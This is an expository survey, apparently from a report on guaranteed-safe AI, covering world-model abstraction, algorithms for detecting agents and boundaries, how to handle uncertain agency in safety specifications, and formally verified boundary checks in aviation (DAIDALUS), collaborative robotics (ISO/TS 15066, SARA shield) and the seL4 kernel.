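Since detail takes effort and computation, it would help to know how much a model can omit without changing the answers. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies this question for world models used to test AI systems before deployment. Such a model needs only to reproduce the statistical relationship between the system's actions and the inputs it receives in return. A world model for testing a robot, for example, doesn't need to include quantum mechanics or the far side of the planet.

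One way to shrink a model is to merge equivalent states. Two states are equivalent if, for every action, they have the same probabilities of producing each outcome and of leading to each group of equivalent states. In the corridor with 10 cm cells, suppose the robot and the patient behave the same everywhere and outcomes depend only on the gap between them. Apart from complications at the two ends, the 10,000 pairs then merge into 199 gaps. If a new rule forbids the robot to stop in front of the bathroom door, its position also matters and most of the reduction is lost.

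Merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues describe each state by the probabilities of everything that could follow it. If no state's description is a weighted sum of the others', no smaller model of the ordinary kind exists. If one is, that state may be redundant, but merging removes only states with identical descriptions, and Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for building the smallest ordinary model. Allowing negative "probabilities" makes it possible to remove every redundancy. The resulting model predicts correctly, but nobody can sample a trajectory from it or say what its states represent. It is therefore unsuitable for checking a boundary rule, which requires trajectories that auditors can read.

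Rosas and colleagues also identify the ε-transducer as the smallest model that uses only past information. It groups all histories that lead to the same predictions, and so marks the limit of what a system could learn from its own actions and observations. They conclude that no single world model is best for every purpose, because efficiency conflicts with interpretability.

Merging states that are equivalent for the AI system preserves what matters to the system, which may not be what matters to a patient. If a robot's sensors can't detect a bruise, and the bruise changes nothing the robot later observes, the model merges the bruised patient with the unhurt one, and "injured" can no longer be defined in it. Adding every stakeholder's predicates to the outcomes before merging prevents this, but each added stakeholder leaves fewer states that can be merged.

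These results also require the smaller model to be exact. For a learned model, engineers would have to measure the error instead. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) reports that current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. He describes a warehouse robot that trains in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has hardly been there and has never met the forklifts that use it.

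An average can hide such an error. Suppose the model is wrong once in 100,000 steps in the main corridor and once in 10 steps in the shortcut. If the robot takes the shortcut on one step in 20,000, the average error is only about 1.5 in 100,000. If it then switches to the shortcut for good, the error is thousands of times larger than the average used in the certificate. Delgrange proposes estimating the error separately for each region and updating certificates during operation, so that the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified. His proposal is a research agenda, with no experiments.

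### One level or several

All this makes it hard to find one level of detail that serves every stakeholder. Dalrymple and colleagues require a model to be detailed enough to express the specification, and acknowledge that more abstract states can make rules easier to write and check but predictions less accurate. The patient's boundary has to be modelled in centimetres and tenths of a second, a household's in months and a state's in years. Covering the United Kingdom in 10 cm cells would take about 24 trillion of them, before adding anyone other than the patient.

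A model that is too coarse can also leave people unprotected. A hospital-wide model might represent patients only as a total count, with a limit of one injury per 10,000 encounters with the robot. If patients with walking frames account for 1% of the encounters and all of the injuries, their risk can be one in 100 per encounter while the hospital stays within the limit. The model doesn't distinguish these patients from others, so no rule in it can protect them specifically.

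Dalrymple and colleagues suggest linking several models at different levels of detail, building them out of one another as scientists treat fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also suggest using stronger models for a system's machinery than for its social surroundings. In davidad's 2022 post, which he now considers largely outdated, a top-level policy likewise plans in abstract terms and leaves tasks that need detailed perception to short-lived policies below it.

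The programme that Ammann now directs made such links a goal in its 2024 call for theory proposals. It sought a language that could express and verify exact equivalence between models, sound abstraction, and approximation within a stated distance. Models of different kinds also had to be able to run side by side and give consistent results wherever they meet.

In the corridor, only the places where the robot and the patient are close together need the extra detail. Cells of 10 cm flag 298 of the 10,000 pairs, and dividing only those pairs into 2 cm cells leaves 17,152 pairs to check instead of 250,000. This check flags exactly the same positions as the fine grid.

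That works because every small cell lies inside one large cell and the rule concerns contact. A hospital model and a household model have no such geometric relationship, so linking them would require variables that both contain, which natural latents might supply. A rule about information would also need the stronger kind of link that Sun and colleagues use. Approximation errors can accumulate from one level to the next.

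Fernando Rosas leads an active project on multi-scale abstractions of world models in Ammann's programme. He also co-authored *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for splitting one large model into linked modules. The method looks for a group of variables that could take input from the rest of the model without influencing it in return, separates that group as a module, and repeats the search on what remains. The paper also shows when several modules can be merged again without changing what an observer sees, which allows the same world to be represented at several scales.

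So far the method covers only networks without feedback. But the patient and the robot form a feedback loop, because she steps aside when the robot approaches and it slows down in response. The method would therefore leave them in a single module, with the boundary between them somewhere inside it.

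## Finding agents and boundaries in simulated worlds

In every model so far, someone had to mark the patient before a boundary rule could protect her. An algorithm that found her from the dynamics alone would save that work and might find people the modellers forgot. Researchers have built such algorithms for small simulated worlds. Some search for things that stay separate from their surroundings, and others search for things that act as if they had goals.

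### Labels that can move

As Demski pointed out, a patient who steps aside when she hears the robot has no fixed set of variables around her. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, therefore let the set change. Their algorithm uses data on many small elements, such as particles, to label each one at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. An element's label can change, but it can't go from inside to environment without first being boundary.

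The algorithm also fits a few summary variables for each label. The inside and environment variables may affect each other only through the boundary. Many labellings meet this condition, so the algorithm uses a Bayesian score that favours the one that describes the data most simply. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times and kept the run with the highest score.

One test world was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock against each other. An older method with fixed labels centred its object on the middle ball regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm produced two main labellings. In the more common one, the swinging balls are the object and the still ones are the environment. Balls belong to the boundary only during a collision, so the boundary is usually empty. In the other, the still balls are the boundary, and the swinging balls are the object on one side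 and the environment on the other. Both labellings are reasonable, but a rule against crossing the boundary would protect different balls in each.

The algorithm did better on a burning fuse. It usually labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary, even though the flame's material is constantly replaced. This is encouraging, because living bodies also exchange matter with their surroundings. Some runs chose the burnt stretch behind the flame instead, but with lower scores. The third test was a point moving chaotically between the two loops of the Lorenz attractor. The algorithm labelled the point "object" on one loop and "environment" on the other. The algorithm's equations treat the two labels symmetrically, so they can't show which side of a boundary to protect.

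In the last test, a random soup of particles formed a cell with a membrane and a nucleus. The algorithm found five objects: the soup, an early and a late membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. It had counted stages of the same object as separate objects. The algorithm might likewise treat a patient who falls asleep as a new object, and a rule tied to the old one would stop protecting her.

Beck and Ramstead warn against using this version of the algorithm for prediction, partly because its labels become uniformly uncertain when no new data arrive. It therefore can't be used in a proof, because a verifier needs labels for future states that nobody has observed.

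### Patterns that survive disturbance

Another way to separate real boundaries from accidental ones is to disturb a pattern and see whether it holds together. In Lenia, a simulated world of gliding patterns, *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) automated the search for varied "animals", which are hard to find by hand. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns that also survive collisions. They added obstacles and searched for rules and starting patterns that would carry a compact clump of matter to a target. The search set targets progressively farther away, eventually among the obstacles, and adjusted the 132 numbers that control the rules.

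Nine of the ten searches produced at least one moving pattern that survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests. Of the 1,600 settings the searches returned, 261 met this standard. A random search with the same budget found 20 in 117,000 tries. The best patterns recovered from damage and changed direction at walls, and several kept apart from copies of themselves even though each was trained alone. They also survived when cells updated at random times instead of all at once, so they don't depend on a global clock, although Critch's measures of their boundaries would.

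The experiment is less informative about how to detect an agent. Hamon and colleagues used a hand-written filter, which checks that the matter neither vanishes nor spreads everywhere, and that it stays in a single clump for long enough. This works in a world with one creature and some obstacles. In the hospital corridor, a laundry trolley would pass this filter, and a patient holding the nurse's arm would form a single clump with her. Some collisions in Lenia also produced a third creature, and the filter doesn't determine when that creature should get its own boundary.

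### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It chooses left or right, lands where it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so by choosing right the mouse gets it with probability

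0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will choose left. It will also choose left if they alter the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

The algorithm changes one part of the system at a time, holds the rest fixed, and records what responds. It then cuts some connections to tell goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse also stops responding to the cheese, which shows that it was choosing for the sake of the cheese.

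Kenton and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, but no patient does. They apply the method to worked examples on paper, not to a running system. The basic version is also slow. With ten variables and a mechanism for each, it could need about 100 million comparisons even if each variable and mechanism had only two possible values, though faster algorithms exist.

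The algorithm has two reported failures. When a human and a robot share a goal, it merges them into one agent. This would be dangerous in a hospital, where a nurse and a patient who both want only the patient's recovery would be treated as a single agent, and the nurse could hold the patient down for an injection without crossing a boundary. The algorithm can also miss an agent that can reach its goal only by influencing how another agent decides.

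Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people as sets of behaviours, which causes a further problem. In the contact calculation, the patient's set stays the same whatever the consequences of her steps, so the test finds no agent. Leaving out her reasons makes the proof possible, but this method needs them to find an agent.

### Agency as the better explanation

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to infer agency from behaviour alone, without interventions. They compare two explanations of what a system does. As a "device", it follows a table of reactions, such as "turn when there is a wall ahead". As an "agent", it mostly takes the best action for reaching some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

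P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their likelihoods give these results:

| Behaviour of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | about 4 in a billion |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 99.9% |
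| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 99.999% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 8% |
| Heads for one balloon, then another; goals may change | almost 100% |
| The same path; goals may not change | about 1 in a trillion |

The last two rows describe the same behaviour, so whether the triangle counts as an agent depends only on whether the observer's idea of an agent allows it to change its mind. The random walk is also worrying, because a confused patient wandering the corridor may move similarly. The method also presupposes a boundary, since someone has to specify the system and its inputs and outputs in advance.

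In *Artificial Empathy* (August 2026), Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan had an AI system use itself as its model of an agent. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid, then used a copy of its networks as the starting point for a system that watched a second agent, which was heading for an edge of the grid, and a decoy that moved at random. The system had to learn what the second agent was doing without being told which of the two was the agent. After 35 episodes, it imitated the second agent far better than a random walk would have, and performed almost as well as the agent itself.

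Kuhn and colleagues conclude that their agent had implicitly solved the detection problem. This is plausible, but a decoy that moves at random is easy to reject, and a floor-cleaning robot, which doesn't move at random, may be harder. They also chose a starting agent that was built like the one it watched, and have not tested less similar pairs. A delivery robot would have to recognise patients, who are much less like it.

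Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, goes furthest in doing without a list of agents. He works with cellular automata, grids of cells that change by fixed rules, and considers every pattern on every finite set of cells. For each pattern he asks how likely it is that someone trying to maximise a utility function u would have put that pattern there. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability that u represents what the pattern "wants", and the pattern's welfare over a history h is

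U = Σ P(u | pattern) u(h)

A meaningless pattern should mostly get constant utility functions, so that nothing that happens makes it better or worse off. This definition is not a working detector. One natural choice of starting probabilities is uncomputable, and the total over all patterns may be infinite. The total also counts overlapping patterns separately, such as the nurse, the nurse without one shoe, and the nurse plus her clipboard.

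### Stones and predictable people

A boundary separates the inside of a system from the outside, but whether the system is an agent depends on why the inside does what it does. A stone propping the ward door open has a better boundary than the patient in several ways. Its surface is easy to find, little gets through, and you can infer almost everything about how the outside affects the inside from the state of that surface. Yet the stone would stay where it was if someone rehung the door to swing the other way. Kenton and colleagues make the same point with a rock that happens to block a pipe and would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

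Self-repair doesn't mark the difference either. The flame on the fuse maintains itself while its material changes, and it wants nothing.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat on its own as an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on even if the heater began to cool the room, but they do count a thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room.

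People can also fail these tests. A sedated patient can't learn that the effects of her actions have changed, so she doesn't adapt, but she still has a body that a robot must not strike. "Agent" and "stakeholder" are therefore different categories, and a specification that protected only detected agents would not protect her while she is sedated, when she needs it most.

Dalrymple allowed that a very capable AI system might also predict people too well to need the idea of an agent. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, his questioner suggested that other people are sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you lack information about their inner state, and that the boundary would disappear if you had a detailed brain scan and could simulate it.

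This is true when agency is defined as the better explanation. Suppose a simulation of the patient gives each of her steps a probability of 0.99, while the best account of her goals gives each one 0.9. After 50 steps, the odds are (0.99/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 117 to 1, in favour of "device". Orseau and colleagues would also penalise the simulation for the length of its description, but they allow this penalty to depend on what the observer already knows, so it may be very small for a system that already has the scan.

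The other definitions still work when a simulation predicts the patient well. Critch's infiltration takes the patient's interior as given, so it can be zero even if the simulation predicts her perfectly. An accurate simulation would also predict that she would choose differently if her actions had different effects, so she still passes the adaptation test. A specification should therefore not rely on the AI system's own classification of who is an agent.

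Agents in the model should also be identified before the AI acts. If a robot blocked every route but one, the patient would have nothing to choose, and her path would no longer be evidence of a goal. If nothing she did made any difference to her, the adaptation test would detect no decision. Testing for agents in the version of the model where the AI does nothing would prevent the AI from making people look like devices in this way.

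### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no method can settle who is an agent without further assumptions. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts in pursuit of it. Each condition, they argue, depends on a choice that the system itself doesn't determine:

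- The boundary of a person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- The source of an action depends on which variables are in the causal model.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change of rule does.

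They call these choices a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted the point about variables. If a model leaves out the nurse's choice but includes the door she opens, their algorithm may label the door's movement as the decision.

The argument shows that different frames can give different answers, but not that every frame is equally good. A frame in which the nurse is not an agent would have to leave out most of what she does. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice of frame. For guaranteed-safe AI, the frame is one more modelling assumption that auditors can write down and debate, though in close cases such as the cleaning robot, the answer may depend on the frame alone.

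### When the specification is unsure

In practice, a detector would give degrees of confidence. Suppose it gives a credence of 0.999 that the nurse is an agent whose boundary counts, 0.3 for the floor-cleaning robot and 0.01 for the thermostat. The delivery robot is carrying medicines that must stay cool, but the thermostat is set too high. The cleaning robot has stalled across the ward door, and the delivery robot would have to push it aside to get through. As in the contact example, the specification allows a 3% chance of a violation per trip.

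One option is to protect every candidate agent. The delivery robot then may not push the cleaning robot or override the thermostat, so it waits in the corridor and the medicines spoil. The list of candidates is also hard to limit. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) uses a deliberately weak definition that includes bacteria, and protecting everything that meets it would rule out disinfecting the floor. Yet a verifier that treats uncertainty about agency as Knightian has to protect every candidate, including the thermostat.

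Another option is to protect only candidates above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the nurse is safe and the medicines arrive, but every candidate below the threshold loses all protection. If the hospital had ten cleaning robots, each with an independent 0.3 chance of counting, the chance that at least one did would be 97%, yet the rule would protect none of them. The wandering patient is a worse case, because if her movements give her a credence of 0.08, like the random triangle, the rule puts no limit on how often the delivery robot may run into her.

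The third option weights each possible crossing by credence, much as Oesterheld weights utility functions by their probability. The rule adds up credence times probability of crossing over all candidates and keeps the total below 3%. The table gives the highest chance of a crossing that each rule permits for one candidate when the robot crosses no other boundary:

| Rule | Nurse (0.999) | Cleaning robot (0.3) | Wandering patient (0.08) | Thermostat (0.01) |
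|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect all | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 3% | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Weight by credence | 3% | 10% | 37.5% | no limit |

With weighting, the delivery robot can adjust the thermostat but still can't push the cleaning robot aside, and it is allowed a risk of more than one in three of striking the patient. With a stricter limit, weighting has almost the same effect as protecting everyone. For example, if the limit is one in a million, an override of the thermostat that is certain to happen counts as 0.01, which is 10,000 times the limit.

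Weighting also leads to strange choices if the robot uses it to pick the least bad plan. The robot would accept a 30% chance of hitting the nurse to avoid definitely pushing the cleaning robot. It would even hit her for certain (0.999) rather than override a hundred thermostats (1.0). To prevent this, someone has to decide how much worse hitting a nurse is than changing a thermostat, because a boundary alone doesn't determine that.

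A more workable design would count every living human body as a stakeholder, whatever the detector reports, and use detection only to add other candidates. This would fully protect both the wandering patient and the sedated one. For doubtful candidates, the design could forbid destruction but allow minor interference, so the delivery robot could nudge the cleaning robot but not crush it. However, people would have to identify the human bodies in the model, which detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

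### From grids to hospitals

The successes come from very simple worlds. Kuhn and colleagues used 225 squares with one agent and one decoy, all in full view. Orseau and colleagues used one triangle with four possible goals. The corridor model with 10 cm cells had about 16 trillion combinations of positions for two people and two robots, without counting internal states such as heartbeat or memory. Beck and Ramstead judged their results partly by whether they matched what people see, which is easy with five balls but much harder in a model whose variables nobody can picture.

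Hamon and colleagues also note that cellular automata differ from living things in having a fixed grid, clearly defined states and rules that operate at one scale, whereas real processes run at several connected scales. A city also has households, firms and councils, all of which adapt when the effects of their actions change. A detector that worked there would find people inside firms inside cities, and someone would still have to decide which of them the specification protects.

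Failures in simulated worlds are more likely to carry over to real settings than successes are. If an algorithm finds two good ways to divide five balls into groups, a hospital is unlikely to have only one good division. Similarly, if changing one assumption about goals switches an object's classification from almost certainly an agent to almost certainly a device, the same change can cause a patient to be classified as a device.

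The adaptation test is most likely to work in a world model, because a verifier can change the effects of actions there without experimenting on anyone. But the model has to represent how people respond to consequences, as well as the range of things they might do. Auditors could then run the test on a finished model to look for anything that adapts but that nobody has marked as a stakeholder. They would lose some time checking false alarms, but stakeholders already marked by hand would be as well protected as before even if the test missed others.

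## Working systems that already check boundary rules

Software already checks boundary rules around aircraft, around people who work next to robot arms, and between programs on a computer. Surveillance data, a motion-tracking system or a configuration file identifies the stakeholders, so the software doesn't have to discover them, as the algorithms for simulated worlds try to do. Without having to solve that problem, engineers have written precise predicates and proved theorems about those predicates.

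### Aircraft

Pilots are supposed to stay "well clear" of other traffic, and traditionally they judged by eye what that meant. An unmanned aircraft has nobody on board to look out, so its software needs a formal definition. Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, presented one in 2015 along with the NASA software of that name, which warns remote pilots about conflicts. Their predicate takes the positions and velocities of two aircraft. By default, it reports a violation when both of these conditions hold:

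- Horizontal: the aircraft are within 4,000 feet of each other, or they are on course to pass within 4,000 feet and a measure of the time left, τ, is at most 35 seconds.
- Vertical: their altitudes differ by at most 450 feet.

For aircraft that are getting closer,

τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

where r is the horizontal distance between them, c is the speed at which it is shrinking, and D is 4,000 feet. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are 10,000 feet apart. If they are flying straight at each other and closing at 500 feet per second (about 300 knots), τ is 16.8 seconds and they are in violation. The violation began when they were about 18,400 feet apart. If they are flying side by side at the same speed, they are well clear, and would still be at 5,000 feet. This boundary depends on where things are heading as well as where they are, which a boundary at the patient's skin does not.

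Before anyone settled on a definition, NASA researchers proposed three properties that it should have. They used PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove them for a whole family of definitions. NASA lists them as follows:

- Inclusion: with suitable thresholds, the well-clear volume is larger than the one used by TCAS, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision.
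- Symmetry: both aircraft reach the same verdict about whether they are well clear.
- Local convexity: if neither aircraft manoeuvres, there is at most one period of violation, so the verdict can't switch back and forth during a single pass.

The expert panel choosing a definition treated all three conditions as necessary, which helped eliminate two of the three candidates. A similar approach might work for boundaries in general, since people who can't agree on a definition may still agree on the conditions any definition must meet.

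DAIDALUS also works out which headings, speeds and climb rates would lead to a violation within a set time. Muñoz and colleagues proved in PVS that the algorithm marks a change of heading as a conflict exactly when it would cause a violation in that time. The proof uses a very simple world model in which the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, while the pilot's own aircraft turns or accelerates at a constant rate and then flies straight. The theorem therefore covers only one predicted future for each manoeuvre, whereas the bound on contact with the patient had to hold for everything she might do. If the other pilot turns, the prediction is wrong until the next update.

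The proofs also apply to the mathematical version of the algorithms, not to the code. Muñoz and colleagues compared the Java and C++ versions with the mathematical one on 95 difficult encounters and found disagreements in fewer than one time step in a thousand. This test is good evidence that the code matches the mathematical version, but it is not a proof. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) goes further, though only for the violation check, by using a tool that proves that a monitor's compiled code behaves as its specification requires.

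Special Committee 228 of RTCA, a US standards organisation, sets the thresholds. Its standard for unmanned aircraft has a mathematical definition of well clear at its core, and NASA reports that the standard includes DAIDALUS as an appendix. The well-clear volume has to be large enough not to alarm controllers and other pilots, but small enough not to disrupt traffic. According to *Formal Analysis of Extended Well-Clear Boundaries for Unmanned Aircraft* (2016), the original alerting logic behaved in unexpected ways, and the standards organisation adopted a correction that came out of the formal analysis.

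This proves that the algorithms judge the boundary correctly, given accurate data. It doesn't prove that aircraft will stay well clear, which also depends on what the remote pilot decides to do. Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle's *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS* later added ways to handle inaccurate sensors. But DAIDALUS can't check the boundary of a hazard that hasn't been entered into it. *GURU* (2026) describes a simulated encounter with falling debris, in which the surrounding software had to represent the fragments and pass their positions and speeds to DAIDALUS. The experiment used thresholds of 2 km horizontally and 500 m vertically.

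A symmetric predicate always gives both aircraft the same result, so it can't be used to determine which of them intruded on the other. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars that researchers at Mobileye published in 2017, assigns fault. A car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time even if that car brakes as hard as it can. The required gap also assumes that the car behind speeds up during its reaction time and then brakes only moderately. For example, if both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of one second, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² in front, the gap must be at least 56.5 metres. A driver who lets the gap shrink below this and doesn't brake is at fault for the crash. If another car cuts in and the driver behind responds as the rules require, the driver who cut in is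 at fault.

This is close to the distinction between a crossing and a violation. It works because traffic already has conventions about who must give way, which the rules turn into formulas. The hospital corridor has few such conventions, though a hospital could write some.

### Robots within reach of people

Traditional industrial robots work behind fences. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a space with people. One of its four modes of operation allows a moving robot to touch someone, as long as force and pressure stay below the limits for the body part it touches.

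*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces the limits to a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force as for slow, sustained contact. In 2025, ISO included these limits unchanged in Annex M of ISO 10218-2, its revised standard for industrial robot systems.

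To turn a limit on force into one on speed, the specification treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue. If the tissue can safely absorb energy E, the highest safe speed is

v = √( 2E × (1/m_R + 1/m_H) )

where m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. For a hand, E is 0.49 joules for a blunt surface and m_H is about 0.6 kg. An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg may then move at up to 1.4 metres per second. But if the hand is trapped against a table, it can't recoil, which has the same effect as making m_H infinite. The limit then falls to about 0.48 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification itself doesn't treat the trapped hand separately in this model, and they recommend doing so.

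Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, built a safeguard, SARA shield, around this difference. For each part of the robot and each part of the body, its safety predicate is true if at least one of these holds:

- They can't touch.
- They can touch, but the body part can't get trapped, and the robot's energy is below the limit for free contact.
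- The body part can get trapped, and the robot's energy is below the lower limit for trapped contact.

Some of the limits, in joules, show how much depends on the shape of the robot:

| Body part | Blunt surface | Sharp edge, body part free | Sharp edge, body part trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

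(A 100-gram weight dropped from 2 cm lands with about 0.02 joules.)

The world model represents the person as a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. Every part of the body may move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second. At each control step, the software plans the robot's next movement followed by a complete stop, and calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the robot has stopped. If stopping takes 0.3 seconds, a hand could move about half a metre in that time. If the predicate holds throughout the plan, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise it carries out the stop that the software verified in the previous step. A robot that starts from a standstill therefore always has a verified way to stop.

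The short horizon keeps the set of behaviours small, so the robot avoids the large loss of performance that an unrestricted patient caused in the corridor. Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table and replayed the recordings next to a simulated robot. With SARA shield, the robot covered 93% of the distance it covered with no safeguard. It covered 59% with an earlier provably safe method, which stops the robot before any contact, and 7% with a rule that stops it whenever anyone comes near. When SARA shield didn't distinguish between free and trapped contact, the figure fell to 82%. Thumm and colleagues also measured 100 impacts on a real robot that simulated trapped body parts, and none exceeded its limit.

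The proof holds only if the sensors locate the person to within a known error, the software has a map of everything a person could get trapped against, and the person does not actively move into a painful contact. A separate mechanism has to limit the force of prolonged squeezing. Some of the limits for sharp edges also depend on the assumption that human skin responds like the dew claws of animals.

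The standard's calculations are also open to dispute. Its formula takes a robot's effective mass to be half its moving mass plus its load. Zanella and colleagues report that this is often too cautious, but that in some positions the real effective mass is higher and the formula permits too much speed. Thumm and colleagues add that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits even at 0.25 metres per second, which the standard treats as a safe speed. The 2025 edition provides a partial check by requiring whoever installs the robot to measure the forces and pressures of contact, which the 2011 edition did not require (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

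Little of this would help with the delivery robot in the corridor. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-1:2025, the part of the standard addressed to manufacturers, does not cover healthcare robots, service robots that interact with the public, or applications on mobile platforms. The delivery robot falls under all three. A limit based on the pain of the 100 healthy adults may also be too high for the patient with the drip stand, who may bruise easily.

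### Programs on one computer

An operating system's kernel decides which program may use which memory. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers have proved that it enforces two properties, integrity and confidentiality, at the boundaries between programs. Integrity means that no program can change data it has no permission to change. Confidentiality, a form of noninterference, means that a program's secrets cannot affect what unauthorised programs can observe. Integrity restricts what gets in, which roughly matches Critch's infiltration, and confidentiality restricts what gets out, which roughly matches his exfiltration.

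The world model is a mathematical description of the seL4 kernel and the processor it runs on. The proofs connect the security properties to the C code, which ran to 8,830 lines in 2013, and for some processors to the compiled program. Whoever configures the system writes a policy specifying which programs may communicate. There is no numerical threshold, because the confidentiality property forbids any leak that the model can represent. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation then behind seL4, listed further restrictions when it announced the confidentiality proof: devices could not access memory directly or interrupt the kernel, and nobody could change the communication channels once the system was running.

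The seL4 page *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted, including that a few hundred lines of low-level code and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, and that the hardware works as the model predicts. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can flow, an assumption the page says is false.

The missing channels involve time. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. When one program runs, it pushes some of another's data out of the cache, which slows the second program down. The second program can use the pattern of delays to infer what the first was doing, and some attacks can recover secrets this way. The kernel has still enforced every rule in its specification, because no program has read forbidden memory. *Can We Prove Time Protection?*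 (2019) explains that the verification did not model time, so it could not rule out such leaks.

This is the most relevant of the three cases for guaranteed-safe AI, because it is the only one whose designers expected an opponent to search for gaps. In the other two cases, the other pilots and the factory workers aren't trying to find harms that the predicate misses. The history of timing leaks suggests that a capable AI system would find such harms among the influences that the model leaves out.

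Closing the gap has taken years. Ge (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed that the operating system should protect programs from each other's effects on timing, as it already protects their memory. It does this in three ways:

- It gives each group of programs its own part of the larger caches.
- It clears the processor's other short-term memory when it switches between groups.
- It makes every switch take the same time, so that the clearing itself reveals nothing.

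Common Intel and Arm processors held some information that no instruction could clear. Hardware researchers later gave an open-source processor an instruction to clear such information. The instruction required 0.4% more silicon, and the researchers found that it closed every known timing channel of this kind on that chip.

To prove that the method works, Buckley, Sison and colleagues had to reason about processors whose exact behaviour manufacturers deliberately leave unspecified. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), they replaced the unknown sequence of memory accesses with the set of all addresses a program might touch, and their proof covers every possible sequence within that set. Because a more detailed model can only rule out sequences, this sound abstraction should avoid the refinement paradox that usually affects rules about information. The proof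 shows that no information leaks across the boundary through timing, provided that the kernel's model keeps to those sets and the hardware meets a written list of requirements.

No one has yet proved that the real kernel meets the first condition. In July 2026, Sison reported in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the proof for the kernel's abstract model was in progress and that the proof for the C code would follow. These proofs cover only programs that are completely isolated from each other. One-way communication, in which the recipient can't signal back through timing, needs further hardware support that the team is still building into the system. In *Where are we with time protection?*, a talk scheduled for September, Sison says a new approach removes the main cause of damage to seL4's existing proofs. Buckley and colleagues also assume a single-core processor and leave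 out leaks through heat, power use and sound.

ARIA's move to cybersecurity makes sense because engineers designed the boundaries between programs, so the world model can start from the same documents as the system. Even there, the model did not cover a whole class of leaks.

### Which conditions fail for other stakeholders

In all three fields, the boundary being checked belongs to a known party, people agree on what to measure, and someone has the authority to decide what is allowed. The last two rows of the table show how these conditions weaken for other boundaries.

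| Boundary | How the checker knows whose it is | What it measures | Who decides what is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Surveillance data | Feet and seconds | A standards committee |
| Worker's body | Motion tracking | Joules, or newtons | A standards committee, using pain tests |
| Program on seL4 | Configuration | Whether another program can observe any difference | Whoever configures the system |
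| Patient's decisions | Someone marks the patient in the model | No agreed measure | The hospital and the law of consent, in part |
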